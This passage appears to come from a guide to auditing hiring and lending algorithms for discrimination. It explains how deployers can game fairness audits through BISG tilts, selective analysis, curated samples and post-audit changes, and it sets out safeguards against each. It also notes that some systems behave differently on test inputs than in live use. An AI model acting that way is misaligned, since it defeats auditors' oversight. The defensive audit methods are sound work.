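| Penalises career gaps: selects 50% without a gap and 10% with one (10% of A and 40% of B have one) | 46%, 34% | 1.9 | 12 ± 8 | 0 identical, 12 realistic | 0 |
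| Rewards a licence the job requires: selects 80% with it and 20% without (60% of A and 40% of B hold it) | 56%, 44% | 1.9 | 12 ± 8 | 0 identical, 12 realistic | 0 |

The impact ratios, from top to bottom, are 0.80, 0.76, 0.74 and 0.79. The four-fifths rule would therefore flag every tool except the one that responds to names.

Imputation works only for the tool that uses postcode. In the other three cases, the groups fare differently within each postcode, and the weighted estimate misses most of the gap. If adding surnames changed the probabilities from 70% and 30% to 95% and 5%, the estimate for the tool that reads names would rise from 1.6 to 8.1.

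Every method gives the same result for the tool that penalises career gaps as for the one that rewards a licence. The tools differ in whether the feature matters for the job, which comparing groups cannot establish. The employer needs evidence that people with the licence, or without a career gap, do the work better. A paired test on the feature itself would show an effect of 40 points for a career gap and 60 for the licence, so the auditor would know which features need that evidence.

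### When the results conflict

Suppose the auditor of the career-gap tool gets 0 from the paired test, 1.9 from imputation and 12 ± 8 from the self-reported sample. The auditor can work out why these results differ by making four checks in the following order.

1. **Did the methods ask the same question?** The paired test asked only whether the tool responds to names, so its zero doesn't conflict with the others. Imputation and the sample both estimate the outcome disparity, and they do conflict.
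2. **Did they cover the same people?** The auditor should compare the dates, the jobs and the cut-off, and check who declined to answer. Small differences in who is included can create an effect. When Vohra and Ravikiran reworded their instructions for some of the applications, the change seemed to lower the scores of Black names by 0.32 points. The Black names in that subset had happened to go on weaker applications, and once the researchers compared like with like, the effect was 0.01.
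3. **Which assumption could have failed?** The weighted estimate assumes that the groups fare alike within each postcode, which the sample can test. Among respondents from the same postcode, A's selection rate is about 12 points above B's, with a margin of about 8, so the assumption fails and the 1.9 is too low.
4. **Could chance explain what is left?** The sample's interval runs from about 4 to 20 points and excludes 1.9, so the auditor should report 12 with that interval. Had the interval included both estimates, the auditor would need more answers before choosing between them. The same check applies to the paired test's zero, which means little if the test could not have detected a real effect. Vohra and Ravikiran checked theirs by planting disparities of known size in the rankings. They recovered a planted gap of 0.50 places as 0.48, but could not distinguish a gap of 0.10 from zero.

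## Detecting and preventing a gamed audit

A deployer usually knows how an auditor will measure its system and often supplies the data, so it can improve the reported figure without improving its decisions as much. Sometimes this is deliberate deception, but it can also happen when honest staff adjust a model or an analysis until the number looks acceptable. The auditor's checks should therefore not depend on proving intent to deceive.

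### Approving people who look Black to BISG

If a regulator estimates race with BISG, a lender gets credit for approving anyone whom BISG considers likely to be Black, whatever that person's race. The economists Greenwald, Howell, Li and Yimfor model this incentive in *Regulatory Arbitrage or Random Errors*. Their lender would approve Black applicants less often than others if nobody regulated it. The regulator limits the gap in approval rates but can only estimate that gap from BISG probabilities. The lender's most profitable response is to set

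approval rate = constant − d × B + t × b

Here B is 1 for a Black applicant and 0 for anyone else, b is the applicant's BISG probability of being Black, d is the gap without regulation, and t is the tilt towards applicants with high BISG probabilities. The lender raises t until the estimated gap satisfies the regulator. It has no reason to reduce d, so the gap between Black applicants and other applicants with the same BISG probability stays the same.

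Suppose a lender has equal numbers of applicants in two areas. One area is 80% White and 20% Black, and the other is 20% White and 80% Black. In both areas, the lender approves 60% of White applicants and 40% of Black applicants, so the true gap is 20 points. The areas' approval rates are 56% and 44%. Weighting those rates by each area's racial shares gives estimates of 53.6% for White applicants and 46.4% for Black applicants, a gap of 7.2 points. The table shows what happens if the lender then tilts its approvals.

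| Policy | Mostly White area (White, Black) | Mostly Black area (White, Black) | True overall rates (White, Black) | True gap | Weighted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tilt | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 60%, 40% | 20 | 7.2 |
| 12 points more for everyone in the mostly Black area | 60%, 40% | 72%, 52% | 62.4%, 49.6% | 12.8 | 0 |
| 6 points more in the mostly Black area, 6 fewer in the other | 54%, 34% | 66%, 46% | 56.4%, 43.6% | 12.8 | 0 |

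Under either tilt, both areas have the same overall approval rate, so the estimated gap is zero and the estimated impact ratio is 1. The true ratios are 0.79 and 0.77, which fail the four-fifths rule. Regression across the two areas correctly estimated a 20-point gap before the tilt, but now also gives zero. In the last row, the lender approves no more people than before, and Black applicants in the mostly White area do worse than without the tilt.

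The tilt still narrows the true gap by about a third. In a numerical example that Greenwald and colleagues fitted to real loan data, it narrows the true gap much more, from 4.4 points to 1.1, when the estimated gap falls to zero. That result is probably too favourable, because the regulator in the calculation divides by the true number of Black applicants, and the paper's figures imply that BISG counts fewer. A regulator who divided by BISG's own count would see equal rates sooner, and more of the true gap would remain.

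### What the small-business loan data show

The loan data cover about 47,500 applications from 2017 to 2019 on Lendio, an online marketplace that forwards small firms' applications to lenders. The researchers estimated each owner's race from a photograph, usually from LinkedIn, using software whose output they checked by hand. In a separate set of loans where owners had stated their race, this estimate correlated with the stated race at 0.87, compared with 0.52 for BISG.

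By the image-based measure, lenders approved 8.5% of applications from non-Black owners and 6.2% from Black owners, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. By BISG, the rates were 8.3% and 7.0%, a gap of 1.3 points.

BISG can understate a gap even when the lender takes no account of BISG, as in the first row of the table, so the smaller gap under BISG is not in itself evidence of a tilt. A tilt should also make approval rise with the BISG probability among people of the same race. In the Lendio data, lenders approved 5.6% of applications from Black owners whom BISG labelled Black and 6.7% from Black owners whom it missed, the opposite of what a tilt would produce. Among non-Black owners, the rates were nearly the same, at 8.7% for those BISG labelled Black and 8.5% for the rest. A tilt could still be present, because BISG tends to miss Black owners who are better educated or live in richer areas,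 and without a tilt their advantage might have been larger. The data included no measure of each applicant's credit risk that could settle the question.

Differences between lenders are also suggestive. The researchers compared the BISG estimate of each lender's approval rate for Black applicants with the image-based rate. The BISG estimate was more often too high for banks and more often too low for fintech lenders, which operate online and rely more on automated decisions. The Lendio comparison was noisy, but the pattern was clearer among 369 lenders in the Paycheck Protection Program, the US government's pandemic loan scheme for small businesses. For these lenders, the researchers compared the share of loans that went to Black owners, because they had no data on rejected applications. Fintech lenders were 64 percentage points more likely than small banks to serve more Black owners than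 BISG indicated.

Regulators watch banks more closely than fintech lenders, so banks have more reason to look good under BISG. Greenwald and colleagues call this "one interpretation" among many. Fintech lenders may instead attract more of the better-off Black owners whom BISG misses.

An auditor can look for a tilt without knowing anyone's race:

- Group applicants by credit score, income and loan amount, then check whether approval rises with the BISG probability within each group. A lender that judges only credit risk has no obvious reason to produce that pattern.
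- Run a paired test on the address or surname. In the second row of the table, moving an application from the mostly White area to the mostly Black one raises its chance of approval by 12 points.

After a positive result, the auditor should ask the lender for an explanation. The lender may have an honest one, such as a programme for poorer neighbourhoods. Greenwald and colleagues calculate that a regulator who switched from BISG to actual race would move lending towards Black borrowers but also towards richer areas, so a tilt towards poorer areas can do some good. Whatever the explanation, the weighted estimate of zero is wrong, and the audit should not report it as the disparity.

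### Tuning a model to imputed labels

A lender can produce the same tilt by accident when it searches many alternative models for one with a smaller disparity and measures that disparity with BISG. The search then favors models with lower BISG estimates. In the two-area example, a model that approved 52.5% of White and 47.5% of Black applicants everywhere would have a true gap of 5 points but a weighted estimate of 1.8. The search would rank it below the tilted model, which has a true gap of 12.8 points but an estimate of zero.

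Tuning to imputed labels can still help. *Impact on bias mitigation algorithms to variations in inferred sensitive attribute uncertainty* (2025) tested six bias-reduction methods on three datasets, using race or gender labels imputed with varying accuracy. When the labels were reasonably accurate, the adjusted models were fairer than unadjusted ones and about as accurate. The method least sensitive to labelling errors changes the input data so that each feature has a similar distribution in every group.

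The problem arises when the deployer measures its improvement with the same labels it used to tune the model. The lender in the example would report that it had eliminated a 7.2-point gap, although it had actually reduced a 20-point gap to 12.8. An auditor should ask which labels the deployer used to choose its model and then test the model with different labels, preferably self-reported ones.

### Choosing the analysis after seeing the results

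A deployer can also game an audit without changing its system, by choosing a favourable way to analyse it. Meding and Hagendorff (2023), in *Fairness Hacking*, compare this to p-hacking, in which researchers try different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. They distinguish changing the groups analysed from changing the fairness measure. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, use the term "d-hacking" for a similar problem, which they stress can be unintentional.

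A deployer that chooses which period to audit can pass by chance. Suppose a tool judges 200 men and 200 women each quarter, and its true selection rates are 40% for men and 30% for women, an impact ratio of 0.75. In any one quarter, the measured ratio has about a one-in-three chance of being 0.8 or more, which passes the four-fifths rule. Over two years, the probability that at least one of the eight quarters passes is about 95%. If the auditor uses all the data from the two years, the probability of passing is about 9%. A deployer that chooses among regions or job types can exploit real differences between them as well as chance.

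Pooling can hide a disparity too. Suppose an employer selects 50 of 100 men and 30 of 100 women, a ratio of 0.6. Nine other employers of the same size use the same tool and select half of each group. The pooled ratio is 480/500, or 0.96. New York's rules allow such pools, but readers can't tell from the published figure that one employer selects far fewer women than men.

Gerchick and colleagues found signs of this problem in New York's published audits. Several employers had posted identical results for the same vendor's tools, probably from one underlying analysis, and readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from each employer. Some 2024 reports appeared to use data from the same period as the 2023 reports. Others replaced the previous year's report at the same web address, which makes it harder to see whether the method changed.

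A deployer can also game an audit by leaving out groups, and corrections for multiple testing do not prevent this. If an analyst tests 20 attributes that have no effect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will appear significant at the usual 5% level. The simplest correction, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 20 tests a result needs a p-value below 0.25% to count as significant. This protects a deployer against false alarms, but a deployer who wants a non-significant result can also use it to hide a real effect. In the earlier paired test of 1,000 CVs, the name effect had a p-value of about 1%. If the deployer added 19 irrelevant tests and applied the correction, that effect would no longer count as significant. The auditor should therefore fix the list of tests in advance and report the size of every gap along with its p-value.

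An audit's verdict can depend on which fairness measure it uses. Meding and Hagendorff cite the dispute over COMPAS, software that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among people who did not reoffend, Black defendants were more likely than White ones to have received a medium or high risk score. The software's maker replied that a given score meant about the same chance of reoffending for both groups. Both statements can be true when the groups reoffend at different rates. A deployer that calculated both measures could publish only the flattering one, though Meding and Hagendorff do not accuse either side of manipulation.

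An employer may also publish nothing. New York employers largely decide for themselves whether the law covers their tool. *Null Compliance* (2024) raises the question of how much discretion such laws should give the firms they regulate. If employers with poor results are more likely to decide that the law does not apply, the published results will look better than those of all the tools in use.

When an auditor suspects selective analysis, the best check is to repeat the calculation for every reasonable choice of period, cut-off and population. The full set will show, for example, whether the published ratio is the highest of eight results or whether the tool passes at only one cut-off.

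### Samples chosen to look fair

A deployer that picks which records to hand over can pick records that look fair. Suppose an employer selected 500 of 1,000 men and 300 of 1,000 women, so the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.6. It gives the auditor the records of 100 men, 45 of them selected, and 100 women, 36 of them selected. The ratio in the sample is 0.8, which passes.

Even a supervisor who has all the records would struggle to show that the sample was manipulated, because over one in five random samples would differ from the full data by at least this much. With 400 men and 400 women at the same rates, only about one in 8,000 would, so a supervisor would notice. A larger sample therefore makes manipulation easier to detect.

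Lafargue, Monteiro and colleagues (2025), in *Exposing the Illusion of Fairness*, tested how far a deployer could raise a sample's impact ratio without being detected. For each of seven datasets, they trained a model on part of the data and applied it to 5,000 or 20,000 other people from the same dataset. The resulting impact ratios were all below 0.8. They then built samples with higher ratios, either by choosing people from the original data or altering their records, and ran seven statistical checks comparing each sample with the full data. The table gives the highest impact ratio that passed every check.

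| Prediction task | True impact ratio | Best undetected sample, 10% of records | Best undetected sample, 20% of records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income (US population records) | 0.67 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Travel time to work | 0.69 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Bank account fraud | 0.35 | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mobility | 0.45 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Income (Adult census data) | 0.30 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Employment | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
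| Public coverage | 0.32 | 0.35 | none above the true ratio |

In three of the seven cases, the deployer could pass the four-fifths rule undetected with either sample size. The bank fraud case was the easiest to disguise because only about 1% of outcomes were positive, so changing a few records changed the ratio greatly. The researchers gave the deployer a strong position by letting it know which checks the supervisor would run, draw 100 samples at each setting, and keep the best one that passed.

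Checks were better at catching altered records than at catching a careful selection of real ones. Some manipulation methods created people who were not in the original data, and one family of checks rejected these every time on three common datasets. Lafargue and colleagues therefore recommend combining several checks, requiring large samples, and not letting the deployer choose the sample.

All these checks need the full data, including everyone's group, and a supervisor who has that can calculate the true ratio directly. When the deployer has group labels for only some people, the auditor can compare the sample with the full data only on the other columns, which may look normal. In the employer's sample of 200, the overall selection rate is 40.5%, almost the same as the 40% among all 2,000 applicants. The auditor can prevent this problem by drawing the sample at random from a complete list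 and then collecting labels for the people drawn.

### Test sets written by the audited firm

Synthetic candidates give a deployer more control, because the deployer can invent a population on which its system does well. The tool that penalises career gaps, for example, gets a perfect ratio if the deployer gives the synthetic men and women the same gaps. A deployer can also make the cases too easy. If every CV in a paired test is far above or far below the cut-off, a small penalty for Black-sounding names will never change a decision. Comparing the test cases' scores with those of recent real applicants will reveal this. A test of names should include many CVs near the cut-off.

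A firm that expects a name test can train its model to give the same answer whichever name appears. This helps applicants whose names previously counted against them, but other group signals may still affect the result. Suppose the tool ignores names but selects CVs that mention a women's society 10 percentage points less often. If 20% of women and no men mention one, women's selection rate is 2 points lower than it would otherwise be, and a paired test of names would not detect the gap. An auditor should therefore keep some test signals secret from the firm, including clubs, colleges, pronouns and unfamiliar names, and also compare outcomes among real applicants.

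The test may also measure the wrong thing. Zollo and colleagues give the example of a generative model that performs equally well for every group on a standard measure but can still lead to fewer Black and Hispanic candidates being selected than White ones. They also found that results from single exchanges with a chatbot may not carry over to longer conversations, and that users can change a model's behaviour by adjusting its settings. The auditor needs to test the whole decision process, with the settings people use.

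### Changing the system after it passes

An audit covers the decisions the auditor saw, and the deployer may later change the others. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, calculate how much damage this can do in the worst case. The deployer must keep the same decision for every person in the audit set but may change any other. If it wants to widen the gap between two groups, it can do so by at least

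(N − B) / s

Here N is the number of people whose decisions the deployer could reverse to widen the gap, B is the number of people audited, and s is the size of the larger group.

Suppose each group has 1,000 people and the audited system approves 500 of each, so the gap is zero. The deployer could widen the gap by approving the 500 rejected members of one group and rejecting the 500 approved members of the other, so N is 1,000. With 200 people in the audit set, the gap can still reach 80 points, even if the auditor chose all 200 from those 1,000. With 800 people, it can reach 20 points.

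The formula describes the worst case, because it assumes a system that can learn any pattern of decisions. In experiments with ordinary models, the gaps were smaller. Larger audit sets reduced the room for manipulation but did not eliminate it. The auditor needs new cases to detect the change, because the deployer has kept the system's answers on the old audit set the same.

Some systems can also behave differently on test inputs than they do in live use.

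### Safeguards

The auditor should fix the analysis in advance, in a plan that names the outcome, the groups, the period, the cut-offs, any employers whose data are pooled, the rules for leaving people out and the result that would count as a failure. Meding and Hagendorff point to the practice of registering a study with a neutral party before it begins and publishing the result whatever it is. An auditor can do the same by lodging the plan with the regulator. The plan should cover a future period or data the deployer has not yet analysed, because a plan written after the deployer has studied the data offers little protection. Registration also makes it obvious when an audit has started but no report has appeared.

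The auditor should have access to the full log of decisions, check its total against another record, such as the number of application receipts, and choose the sample. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), New York's rules don't specify how the auditor gets access to the system or what evidence to collect. The contract therefore has to settle both before the work begins.

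Auditors should keep a hidden labelled sample, because no amount of proxy data can replace it. *Measuring Fairness of Rankings under Noisy Sensitive Information* (Ghazimatin, Kleindessner and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a recruiting tool that ranks Bob first, then Charles, Alicia and Clair. If the proxy labels Charles a woman and Clair a man, the ranking looks balanced, although both men rank above both women. The paper also proves that, without assumptions about how the proxy's errors arise, a perfectly fair ranking and a completely unfair one can produce identical proxy data.

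After the decisions are made, the auditor can have an independent body ask a random sample of applicants for their demographic group, without telling the deployer who was sampled. For the lender that tilted its approvals by 12 points, 300 answers from each group would give a gap of about 12.8 points with a margin of error of 7.9 points, a range that excludes the BISG estimate of zero. A deployer that learns the results for particular people can tune its system to them, so the auditor should publish only totals and draw a new sample for the next audit.

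The auditor submits invented applications unannounced, through the same channel as real ones, mixed with normal traffic and spread over several months. The deployer should agree to this beforehand, because an unauthorised false application can break the law, particularly in lending, but should not know the dates or the cases. Cases that look too polished or arrive in a batch will reveal the test.

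To check that the copy of the system supplied for the audit behaves like the live one, the auditor runs randomly chosen cases from the live log through the copy and compares the results. If 300 cases all match, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of live decisions would differ. If the system's answers vary between runs, the auditor should compare the mismatch rate with the rate found by rerunning cases on the live system.

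An online platform may refuse to give auditors access to its log. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) considers an auditor who can query a platform only through an interface made for audits, and who checks the platform's answers against other, less reliable data. The paper treats honesty and fairness as separate questions, since a platform may misreport decisions that are fair.

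### What the report must disclose

A reader cannot check for any of this manipulation without knowing how the auditor did the work. Gerchick and colleagues could not find the date on which the employer first used the tool in 86% of the New York audits they collected, or the jobs concerned in 62%. They also calculated how far missing demographic data could change the results. In audits that gave the number of people with unknown race or sex, 70% of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all the unknowns belonged to the group in question. An audit report should state:

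- who commissioned and paid for the audit, and whether another auditor had started or finished one on the same system;
- the system's version, settings and cut-off, the date of first use, and any changes since the audit;
- the period, places and jobs covered, and each employer's share of any pooled data;
- who drew the sample or wrote the test cases, what they based them on, and how many cases were real and how many invented;
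- how the auditor established each person's group, with the number of people whose group was self-reported, inferred or unknown;
- the number and selection rate of the people left out, with the reason for each exclusion;
- the date of the analysis plan, where a reader can find it, and every departure from it;
- every measure, group and cut-off tested, including those with unfavourable results;
- the size of each gap, the margin of error, and the likely direction of any bias in the method;
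- whether the deployer knew the method in advance, and whether it tuned the system with the same data or labels;
- the results of unannounced tests and of the comparison between test and live behaviour, or a statement that the auditor did neither.
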